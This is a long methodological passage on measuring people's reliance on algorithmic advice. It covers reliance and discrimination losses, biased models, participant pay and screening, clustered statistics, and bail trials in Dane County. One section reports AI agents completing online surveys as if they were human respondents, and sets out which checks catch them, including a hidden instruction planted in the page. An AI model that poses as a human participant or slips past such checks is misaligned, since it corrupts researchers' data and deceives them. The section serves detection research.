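Guo and colleagues turn the idea of strategy-graded reliance into formulas. They imagine an ideal user who sees the case, the participant's own answer and the algorithm's advice. The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case and chooses the one with the higher expected score. The comparison requires four average scores:

- **R₀**, the baseline, is the better of two simple policies: always using the participant's own answer or always using the algorithm's.
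- **R**, the benchmark, is the ideal user's score.
- **Rₘ** is the score of an ideal user who has to accept the advice in the same share of disagreements as the participant, but can choose which ones.
- **B** is the participant's actual score.

The most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case is Δ = R − R₀. Guo and colleagues express the participant's losses as fractions of it:

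reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the final answer matches the advice. A person over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal user's and under-relies if it is lower.

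To apply this to the 100 answers, suppose that age, which appears in every profile, reveals where the algorithm is weak:

| Disagreements about defendants | Number | Algorithm right | Participant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 25 or younger | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The ideal user follows the algorithm for older defendants and the participant's own answers for younger ones. She is right in 30 of the 36 disagreements and in the 44 cases where both were right, so she scores 74%. The baseline is the algorithm's 66%, so Δ is 8 points.

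The participant accepted the advice in 18 disagreements, a reliance level of 50%. The ideal user accepts it in 24, or 67%, so the participant *under-relies*, even though the traditional definition puts her over-reliance at 79%. An ideal user limited to 18 acceptances would accept the advice only for older defendants and expect to be right in 15 of those cases. She would keep the participant's answer for the other six older defendants and be right in one, and for the 12 younger defendants and be right in ten. This ideal user's total is 44 + 15 + 1 + 10 = 70%.

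reliance loss = (74 − 70) / 8 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (70 − 62) / 8 = 1

The losses add up to more than 1 because the participant scored below the baseline. Encouraging her to follow the algorithm more often could recover at most 4 points unless she also got better at choosing when to follow it. Teaching her to notice age could recover 8 points.

Now suppose that neither age nor anything else in the profiles distinguishes the disagreements where the algorithm is right from those where it is wrong. The algorithm is then more likely to be right in every disagreement, so the ideal user always follows it and scores 66%. An ideal user limited to 18 acceptances can do no better than choose them at random, so she scores 62%, the same as the participant. All 4 lost points now come from relying too little, not from poor discrimination. (Because R equals R₀, Δ is 0 and the losses can only be stated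 in points.) The participant's answers are the same in both versions, but her inability to tell good advice from bad is a failing only if the cases gave her a way to do it.

Counting lost points instead of comparing reliance levels also avoids exaggerating harmless differences. If a person and an algorithm are both guessing, how often she follows it doesn't affect the score, so calling her over-reliant would be pointless.

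### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three published experiments. In one of them, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by considering their answers as well. The study could therefore show whether people followed the AI more, but it gave them hardly any chance to improve on it. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. Reliance losses were similar in the two groups, so the first group did better mainly because it chose better when to accept the advice.

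Bansal and colleagues (2021) made the AI about as accurate as the participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but find that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the gap between them and the ideal user came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, while information about which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong might have helped.

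The third reanalysis covers the Pennsylvania study, in which Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between participants who answered before seeing the score and those who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues report that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This means their overall level of reliance was closer to the right one, but they were no better at choosing when to rely on the score.

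This last result needs caution because the framework requires each person's own answer, and the participants who saw the score immediately never gave one. Their figures must therefore be based on some substitute. That group also had a slightly higher baseline, which explains part of the contrast. Fogliato and colleagues assigned participants to the groups at random, so the difference in baselines may be due to chance.

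### Objections to the ideal user

The benchmark is hard to estimate because real profiles vary so much that many appear only once in the data, and a probability can't be estimated reliably from one outcome. If an analyst treats each recorded outcome as what the ideal user should have expected, the analysis assumes that the ideal user knew the outcomes in advance. In the 100-case example, the ideal user would then score 80%, missing only the cases in which both answers were wrong, and the participant's discrimination loss would grow from 8 points to 14. The analyst would again be grading decisions by their outcomes, the practice the framework was supposed to replace.

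Guo and colleagues use this method only to get an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, estimate the probabilities within each group and check the estimates on set-aside data. The results in their main text use the upper limit, but they report that the grouping method supports the same conclusions. An experimenter should publish both limits, because the true benchmark lies between them and the gap may be wide.

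The ideal user also knows things that the participant may have had no chance to learn. Nobody told her that the algorithm was weak on defendants under 26, and without feedback she could not have found out. Her discrimination loss shows that this information would be valuable, not that she reasoned badly with what she had. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the same loss can come from misjudging either the AI's accuracy or one's own. They also accept that a change aimed at one kind of loss will usually affect the other.

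The framework fits yes-or-no answers better than probabilities, because its ideal user must choose one of two answers and can't pick a value between them. Suppose a participant estimates a 30% risk, the score is 50% and the true probability is 40%. Either number has an expected Brier score of 0.75, but an estimate of 40% has a better one, 0.76. A real person who averages the two would therefore outperform the ideal user. Most Pennsylvania participants moved part of the way to the score, so their results on the probability task are harder to interpret than those on the yes-or-no task. Guo and colleagues list continuous answers as a problem for future work.

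Finally, the experimenter has to choose a scoring rule, and should instruct and pay participants accordingly. When the risk of re-arrest is 30%, an ideal user who is paid for accuracy will answer "no". An ideal user who thinks that missing a re-arrest is three times as bad as a false alarm will answer "yes", and would consider the advice "will not be re-arrested" bad even if the person is not re-arrested. The framework can handle either preference.

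### Imbalanced models and neglected base rates

The appropriateness rates can also change when the model's errors all point the same way. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* using *class imbalance*, in which some outcomes are much rarer than others in a model's training data. They examined how it combines with *base-rate neglect*, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. In a standard example they cite, only about 7% of women who test positive in breast cancer screening have the disease, largely because just 1% of those screened have it. Many people, including doctors, guess a much higher figure.

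In the experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom diagnosed 120 fictitious patients each with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. For each patient, they saw ten symptoms, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. One AI had learned from equal numbers of patients with each disease. Dengue made up about 90% of the data for the other, which therefore diagnosed it too often. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI, so both were right exactly half the time:

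| | Balanced model | Imbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Participants rarely accepted right advice from the imbalanced model. They also kept more of their own right answers, so a researcher who measured only over-reliance would have called the imbalanced model an improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the one-sided errors and gave up on the model altogether. The last row, which is not in their paper, supports the view that participants were not simply becoming more discerning. On average, they gave up right answers in the face of wrong advice more readily than they corrected wrong answers when the advice was right. (With three diseases, some may have changed to an answer that nobody had suggested,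 so the row is only a rough guide.)

Some of the low relative AI reliance may also reflect sensible use of a base rate that did not apply to the cases. Participants read in the instructions that dengue was "very rare", with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But the researchers had generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the diseases remained evenly distributed in the balanced half of the experiment. A participant who believed the instructions had good reason to reject almost any diagnosis of dengue, but the researchers would have marked her wrong each time the fictitious patient had it.

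The same mismatch complicates the findings on base-rate neglect. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers take this as a sign that people did not neglect the base rate of dengue, but the ratio is high for a disease that participants had just learned was very rare.

The effect of the advice is clearer. Advice from the balanced model multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79. For the imbalanced model the multiplier was twice that, or about 1.58, so the advice moved people towards dengue rather than away from it. Participants using the imbalanced model also came to choose dengue more often before they saw the advice. The researchers added this analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so it is more tentative than the comparison of reliance rates.

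If this holds up, it creates a problem for every measure that uses a first answer. In RAIR and RSR, the first answer stands for what a person would have decided without the algorithm. After 50 cases of one-sided advice, it may already reflect the advice the algorithm would give. If the algorithm then repeats its mistake, the first answer matches the advice, and the case isn't counted in either rate. An experimenter can check for this by comparing late first answers with those of a group that has never seen the algorithm.

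### Choosing a measure

An experimenter with first answers, advice, final answers and outcomes can calculate most of these measures from the same data. Publishing the number of cases in each row of the first table in this section would let readers calculate the rates they prefer. The measure to put first depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people end up with the algorithm's wrong answer? | Traditional over-reliance | Final answers, advice and outcomes |
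| How often do people give up a right answer after wrong advice? | 1 − relative self-reliance | First answers as well |
| How often does right advice lead people to correct a mistake? | Relative AI reliance | First answers as well |
| Do people accept right advice more often than wrong advice? | RAIR + RSR − 1 | Many initial disagreements of both kinds |
| Did the advice do more good than harm? | Change in accuracy, or in the odds of being right | First answers or a control group without advice |
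| Should people follow the advice more or less often? | Reliance level compared with the ideal user's, and reliance loss | An estimate of how often each answer is right in similar cases |
| Could people gain by choosing better when to follow it? | Discrimination loss | The same estimate, with upper and lower limits |

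## Recruiting and paying participants, and analysing their answers

Every measure of reliance depends on participants reading the cases and trying to answer well. Most experimenters recruit them online, pay them a few dollars and never meet them, so they have to check that participants did this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants. The average sample was about 309 people.

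### Screening participants

Online panels let experimenters set entry requirements. Fogliato and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Green and Chen accepted an approval rate of 75%. Their tutorial ended with a comprehension test, and participants could start the task only after answering every question correctly, including one about how the bonus worked.

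An *attention check* tests whether participants are reading. In the Pennsylvania study, three of the descriptions contained an extra sentence, such as "The offender was not rearrested in the three years after release", and participants had to give the matching yes-or-no answer. The instructions warned them about these checks, but about 900 of the 1,438 workers who tried the survey failed one and could not continue. Fogliato and colleagues also rejected fewer than ten people for answering a case in under a second, which left 531 participants.

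Some inattentive people probably passed all three checks. The word "not" appeared at random, so anyone who missed the sentence had an even chance of answering each check correctly, and one chance in eight of passing all three. If everyone who failed missed the sentence every time, there were about 1,030 such people, and roughly 130 of them passed by luck, making up nearly a quarter of the final sample. The pass rate would be about the same if all 1,438 workers were equally careless and noticed the sentence 44% of the time.

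Exclusions can also bias a comparison between groups. Two of the three checks came in the part of the survey where one group answered each case once and the other answered twice. If the longer task made more people careless, the checks would have removed more people from that group. The final groups were similar in size, at 260 and 271, but this is only weak evidence that the checks removed similar numbers from each, because the assignment procedure favoured whichever group was smaller. Experimenters can avoid the problem by placing the checks before the groups begin their different tasks.

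### Ten seconds a case

The participants who passed still worked quickly, taking a median of 10 seconds and an average of 15 to read each case and answer. These figures include second answers about offenders whom participants had already read about. Without the sequential group's answers in the part with the score, the median was 12.2 seconds. A typical description has about 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read at four words a second. Participants who had learned the template could skip to the facts that changed, but they had little time to weigh them.

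If participants add nothing to a score under these conditions, the experiment shows only that quick judgments add nothing, not that careful deliberation would fail too. In the study, correct answers took no longer on average than wrong ones, which is some evidence that more time wouldn't have helped much. But participants chose their own pace and may have spent longer on harder cases, so the comparison can't show what would happen if everyone slowed down. Fogliato and colleagues also repeated their test for anchoring after excluding answers given in under 3, 5 or 10 seconds, and still found no anchoring.

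Many researchers report only the total time for the survey, which can make participants look far more careful than they were:

| What the clock measured | Average | Implied time per case |
|---|---|---|
| From accepting the task on Mechanical Turk to submitting it | 46.7 minutes | 70 seconds |
| From logging in to the survey to submitting it | 28 minutes | 42 seconds |
| The 40 cases alone, concurrent group | 11.4 minutes | 17 seconds |

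The longer times include instructions, questionnaires and breaks. Participants in the concurrent group also spent an average of 12% of their time on cases on a single offender, probably because they had left the screen. An equal split would have been 2.5%. Experimenters should therefore time each case separately and report the median. They can't use accuracy instead of timing to check attention, because a participant can read every word and still be wrong about an outcome that is hard to predict.

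### What an accurate answer is worth

Experimenters often pay by the Brier score to reward honest probabilities. If a participant believes the risk is p and answers q, her expected score is:

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

She can't change the first two terms, and the last is zero only when she answers with what she believes. But squaring makes small errors almost free. Green and Chen paid 8 cents per case multiplied by the score. For someone who believes the risk is 30%, their scheme works out as follows:

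| Answer | Expected score | Expected loss per case | Over 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | none | none |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.08 cents | 2 cents |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.32 cents | 8 cents |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.28 cents | 32 cents |

Improving an answer from 40% to 30% added 0.08 cents to a participant's bonus. Participants earned $20 an hour on average, or 0.08 cents in about a seventh of a second, so spending even one more second on that improvement was a poor use of time. The average bonus was $1.54, four cents more than a participant would have earned by answering 50% every time.

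The Pennsylvania bonus was larger but gave participants no more reason to read the descriptions. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the base rate was 42%. Someone who always answered "42%" and "no" could expect about $1.97 from the 13 cases graded by Brier score and $1.39 from the 12 graded on the yes-or-no answer. That totals $3.36, and the actual average bonus was $3.37. The attention checks, not the bonus, penalised participants who ignored the descriptions.

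The bonus's weakness is that it gives participants little reason to work out a better estimate. This doesn't mean they answered dishonestly, since both teams explained that honest answers would pay best, and most people have no reason to misreport a probability.

The simplest remedy is to pay more. At 80 cents a case, a participant who answered 40% instead of 30% would lose 20 cents over the whole task, but Green and Chen's bonuses would have cost about $8,500 instead of $850. A cheaper remedy is to stop paying for the part of the score that anyone can get without reading the cases, with a bonus such as $20 × (average score − 0.70). A participant who averaged 0.77 would earn $1.40, close to the actual bonus, and would still lose 20 cents for the same misjudgment. But scores below 0.70 would produce a negative bonus, and if the experimenter paid zero instead, a participant who expected to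 finish near 0.70 could gain by gambling on extreme answers.

There is little evidence that larger stakes change how people use a risk score. Neither Green and Chen nor Fogliato and colleagues varied the size of the bonus. Paying for accuracy made no detectable difference in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' bail experiment, but its groups were small. Participants in the flat-pay Pennsylvania pilot spent 9.7 seconds on a case with the score, compared with 16.1 in the main study. The main study added attention checks and a finer scale as well as a bonus, so the bonus may not explain the difference. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines payment in studies of AI-assisted decisions, notes that some describe no incentive scheme. An experimenter could test the effect of larger stakes in her own task by randomly assigning some participants to a bonus ten times as large.

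### Why answers are not independent

The 28,015 pairs of answers in the Pennsylvania study came from only 531 people, and some people are consistently harsher than others. After 20 answers from a harsh participant, the 21st adds little information about people in general.

The *within-person correlation*, ρ, measures how alike one person's answers are. If each person gives m answers, the total of N answers carries about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

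effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is 28,015/531, or about 53. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number is 28,015/6.2, or about 4,500. More answers from the same people would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 531/0.1, or 5,310.

Fogliato and colleagues assumed for simplicity that answers were independent, except when they compared a participant's first and revised answers to the same case. Their strict significance threshold of 0.001 doesn't fully make up for this. A comparison between the sequential and concurrent groups uses 25 final answers per person. If the correlation between one person's answers (ρ) is 0.1, the real standard error is 1.8 times the one calculated under independence. A difference that only just reached p = 0.001 would have a true p-value of about 0.07.

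Their main finding about timing probably still holds. Final estimates were 2.8 points closer to the score in the sequential group than in the concurrent group. If individual distances from the score had a standard deviation of 15 points, this difference would be almost six standard errors with a ρ of 0.1 and nearly four with a ρ of 0.3.

Cases repeat too, with about eight pairs of answers for each offender. If one description happens to sound alarming, all the answers about it will tend to be high. A model with *random effects* allows for both kinds of repetition:

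answer = a + b × s + person + case + noise

In this formula, s is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise, and b is the average effect of seeing it. The person term is how far a participant's answers tend to lie above or below the average, and the case term is how far answers about a defendant tend to do so. The model treats both terms as random draws from larger populations, so the uncertainty around b reflects that other people and other defendants would have given somewhat different results. For yes-or-no answers, the same terms go into a model of the log-odds.

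The score's effect can also vary between defendants. For example, it might raise estimates by 15 points for one and lower them by 5 for another. If the same defendants appear with and without the score, the model must include a term that lets this effect differ between defendants, or it will understate the uncertainty about defendants outside the experiment. Green and Chen used random effects for participants and defendants when they analysed departures from the score, but not in every comparison by race.

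### How many people and how many cases

A *power* calculation estimates how likely an experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. Many researchers calculate it only for the number of participants. Suppose one group sees the score and another doesn't, with P people in each. Everyone judges K cases from a pool of C, and both groups judge every case equally often. The variance of the estimated effect is:

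variance = 2 × (variance between people)/P + 2 × (noise variance)/(P × K) + (variance of the effect between cases)/C

More people reduce the first two terms but not the third. For illustration, assume standard deviations of 8 points between people, 20 points for noise and 10 points for the effect between cases, with 20 cases per person:

| People per group | Cases in the pool | Standard error | Effect detectable with 80% power |
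|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 500 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the smallest effect an experiment can detect, while drawing from a larger pool of cases nearly halves it at almost no cost. Green and Chen's pool of 500 defendants was therefore a good choice. The Japanese sentencing experiments by Watamura and colleagues each had over 1,700 participants but used only one basic murder story. Their results can be precise for that story, but another murder might produce different ones.

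When the pool of defendants is large, each one receives few answers, which makes it harder to measure anything about individual defendants, such as the average estimate participants give without seeing the score.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Reliance data can be analysed in many ways. An experimenter who tests five measures of reliance for a racial difference, separately for scores above and below the first estimate and separately for male and female defendants, runs 20 tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. It prevents most false positives but makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to name one main test and label the rest as exploratory.

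*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan, with a date, before collecting the data. For a reliance experiment, the plan should state the main measure, the number of people and cases, the statistical model and every exclusion rule. The rules for excluding near-ties matter as much as those for excluding careless participants, because dropping cases within five points of the score instead of three can change the average influence.

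A hypothesis written down in advance can still leave open how it will be tested. Green and Chen predicted unequal effects by race, which could have been confirmed by, for example, a difference in influence, in the size of increases or in departures from the score. Fogliato and colleagues set their significance threshold in advance and also applied the Bonferroni correction, which made a chance finding less likely.

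Fogliato and colleagues also published their data and code, with the participants' consent, so anyone who doubts the independence assumption can fit a model with random effects. This requires a row for each case a participant judged, rather than averages per participant. Each row needs codes for the participant and case, along with the first answer, the advice, the final answer, the outcome, the order and the time taken. Where privacy allows, the case descriptions should be public too, because readers need them to judge whether an odd result comes from a few unusual defendants.

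### Answers written by AI

The founding experiments of 2018 to 2021 took place before the public had chatbots that could do such tasks. Researchers who repeat them now have to consider whether the answers come from people or chatbots.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although they had required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms. They counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even just to tidy the grammar, and they had no proof in individual cases. The 80% is not an estimate of how many people would let a chatbot choose a risk percentage. But the gap between the platforms is a strong reason to add new checks before repeating a Mechanical Turk study there.

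Pasted text was one of the more reliable signs that participants had used AI. But blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. After a polite request not to use AI, none of 50 people on Prolific were suspected of using it, but there had been few suspected cases to begin with.

None of their participants used an AI *agent*, a program that reads the pages and fills in the whole survey by itself. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that agents are still rare on most platforms, but warn that they are getting cheaper to use. They had nine agents complete a survey about AI 40 times each. Three of the agents used free software and downloadable models on the researchers' own computer, so the only cost was electricity. Two others cost 4 or 5 cents per survey, while human participants had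 received £0.75 for it.

No single check exposed all nine agents, but the published failure rates show that three checks together would have caught every run:

| Check | Agents caught in all 40 runs |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden from people in the page's code | All five that used free browser software |
| A record of attempts to paste text | Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visit looks | Browser Use and Manus |

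This combination may not work for long, because the runs date from January and February 2026 and nobody had tuned the agents to avoid the checks. Excluding everyone who pastes text would also remove some genuine participants.

Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did, but experiments on risk scores mostly collect percentages and clicks. An experimenter could add an open question, such as why the participant departed from the score in the last case. However, Rilla and colleagues measured how far the average agent's text was from the average person's, which is easier than classifying one respondent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested detectors on survey responses. The detectors recognised simple AI use, but their performance fell towards chance when an agent imitated a particular kind of person.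 Combining several behavioural traces raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector.

Ordinary attention checks can increase the share of AI agents in a sample. A language model that reads every word will easily find a sentence saying that the offender was not rearrested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are agents that always pass, and the other 900 are people who pass at the Pennsylvania rate of 37%. The check would keep 100 agents and 333 people, raising the agents' share from 10% to 23%. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) tested agents on a range of attention checks and found that different models fail on different aspects of them, so a check that stops one agent may let another through.

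A check that is easy for people and hard for agents works much better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an unpublished study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video check. With the same 100 agents and 900 people, this check would keep 17 agents and 882 people, so agents would make up about 2% of the remaining sample.

Even a modest share of agents can distort a measure of reliance. If people move 37% of the way to the score and one respondent in ten is an agent that adopts it outright, the average influence rises to 43%. Experimenters should fix the rule for excluding suspected agents before seeing the answers, and publish the results with and without them.

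## Testing whether judges behave like the participants

In May 2018, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to set bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The district attorney's office asked for $300 in cash. The public defender asked for a *signature bond*, which releases a defendant without payment if he signs a promise to return to court. The PSA also recommended a signature bond. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation. Two months later, the man came to court with no new crimes on his record, but PBS Wisconsin reports that he failed to return to court on 5 October.

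An online participant would have judged this man from a short profile and had no stake in what happened to him. The commissioner heard two lawyers argue about him, which gave him information the score left out. He had to weigh the man's liberty against both the fiancée's safety and the risk of a missed court date. He announced his decision in public and could be blamed for it. He made such decisions regularly, so his experience with the score in one case could affect how he treated it in the next. He waited more than four months to learn the outcome of this case, whereas Dressel and Farid's participants learned each outcome immediately.

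These differences could make judges use a score better or worse than participants do. A judge's private information gives her good reasons to override the score, but fear of blame may push her to follow it anyway.

### The Dane County trial

The hearing took place during a randomised trial that Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and court staff gave the decision-maker a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's local table. Imai and colleagues explain that only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. With or without the printout, the decision-maker had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job,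 family and time in the area.

Imai and colleagues describe a single judge, while the Lab's reports to the county refer to "Commissioners", the officials who hold these hearings. Either way, the trial covers very few decision-makers. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers on both sides also received the score. The trial therefore measures the effect of bringing a score into the hearing, including any change in what the lawyers argued.

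The first results covered 12 of the 30 months. Imai and colleagues used only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. Their counts give these rates:

| | No score (943 cases) | Score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (about $1,000 or less) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
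| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Seeing the score changed the judge's decisions in opposite directions, so the averages make it look as if he ignored it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares his decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which staff calculated for every case whether or not he saw them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, he imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, he imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. The two changes nearly cancelled out because signature bonds were the more common recommendation.

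Overall, agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the printout removed about 19% of the disagreements. The net reduction in the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues was 20%. The close match is partly luck, since the margin of error for Dane County runs from about 6% to 32%. Still, it is evidence that people in court don't follow a score far more, or far less, than people online.

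Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, also found in early data on 2,262 arrests that the type and amount of bail varied less between cases when the judicial officer had the printout. This change was strong and statistically significant, while the shift towards the recommendations was mild. Greater consistency is one of the benefits that supporters of risk assessment hope for, but it doesn't mean that the decisions are correct.

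Griffin and colleagues' summary of the final results confirms the modest shift over the whole trial, with a two-year follow-up. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But the score had no significant effect on new crimes, violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

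The researchers suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the commissioner's decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition such as low cash bail.

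If this estimate is right, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on crime. Suppose the score moves 13% of a group from signature bonds to cash bail, as it did among defendants with a score of 5, and bail prevents misconduct by 5% of those people. The change would then prevent misconduct by 0.13 × 0.05 of the group, or fewer than seven people in 1,000. Finding no effect on outcomes therefore doesn't rule out better decisions, and the shift in decisions is more useful evidence about reliance.

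In the early data, the score also appeared to affect men and women differently. The share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% without the score to 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. With only 400 women in the data, the difference for women has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. Imai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more detailed analysis, but they call it only "potentially suggestive".

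### Comparing the judge with the score alone

Determining whether the score improved decisions requires counting the judge's mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because of the selective labels problem.

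Random assignment offers a way round this. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either receives one, and the records show him behaving well, or receives cash bail unnecessarily. If the first share rises by one point when the judge sees the score, the second must fall by one point. The researchers can therefore measure the *change* in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how much of it there was. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes illustrate this:

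| | No score | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |

In this simple comparison, the score reduced mistakes by a little under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and used an updated version of the data. The rate of missed court dates is 18% in their paper and 29% in the earlier one, so the changes to the data were not all small. They found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three outcomes. This result comes from part of the trial's data and doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

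Their method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. They say the trial's design guarantees this, but in the May 2018 hearing the commissioner mentioned the PSA in front of the defendant. The problem may be small, because hearing that a risk assessment favours release probably won't change a defendant's behaviour much.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, and no court would have allowed one. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the judge with the PSA's recommendation because most of the necessary outcomes are known. Take the 943 cases in which the judge saw no score:

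- **In 659 cases, the judge and the recommendation agreed.** Any mistakes are the same for both and cancel out.
- **In 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.** The records show how these defendants behaved on a signature bond.
- **In 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail.** Nobody knows how these defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

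Suppose that 25% of the 195 went on to commit a new crime. The recommendation was then right about 49 of them and the judge about 146, so following the recommendation would have produced 97 more mistakes. If none of the defendants in the other 89 cases would have committed a new crime, following the PSA there would have avoided 89 mistakes, and it would still have made eight more than the judge overall. If all of them would have, it would have made 186 more. The PSA therefore does worse than the judge whatever the 89 missing outcomes are. Data from the group with the score narrow the range further, because the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended them, which revealed more outcomes.

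With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. For violent crime, it would also have led to significantly more mistakes overall. They then varied how much each kind of mistake counts. For missed court dates, the judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Below these thresholds, the results don't clearly show which is better. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

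This comparison largely rewards leniency. The judge imposed cash bail in 25% of the cases without a score, while the PSA recommended it in 36%. If about 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime on a signature bond, giving everyone a signature bond would be a mistake in only 5% of cases. The judge's cash bail would be justified in at most those 5%, so he would be mistaken in at least 20%. He does better than the PSA by this measure but far worse than giving everyone a signature bond, which requires no judgment. The PSA's recommendation also depends on the county's table, and a harsh table can make a useful score perform badly on this measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results, which are based on around 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of their method.

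### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) removes the effect of leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. It studies bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where judges saw a risk assessment and a recommendation, and often overrode the recommendation. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, so grading their decisions as forecasts is fairer than usual.

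Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, of whom 18% miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm with the same release rate would release the 80% with the lowest scores. She detains some of these people, so their outcomes are missing. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some of her colleagues release more of this low-scoring group than she does. If misconduct in the group is 14% for judges who release 85% of it and 15% for judges who release 95%, extending a straight line through these rates to 100% gives an estimate of 15.5%. By this estimate, the judge's overrides raise misconduct by 2.5 percentage points.

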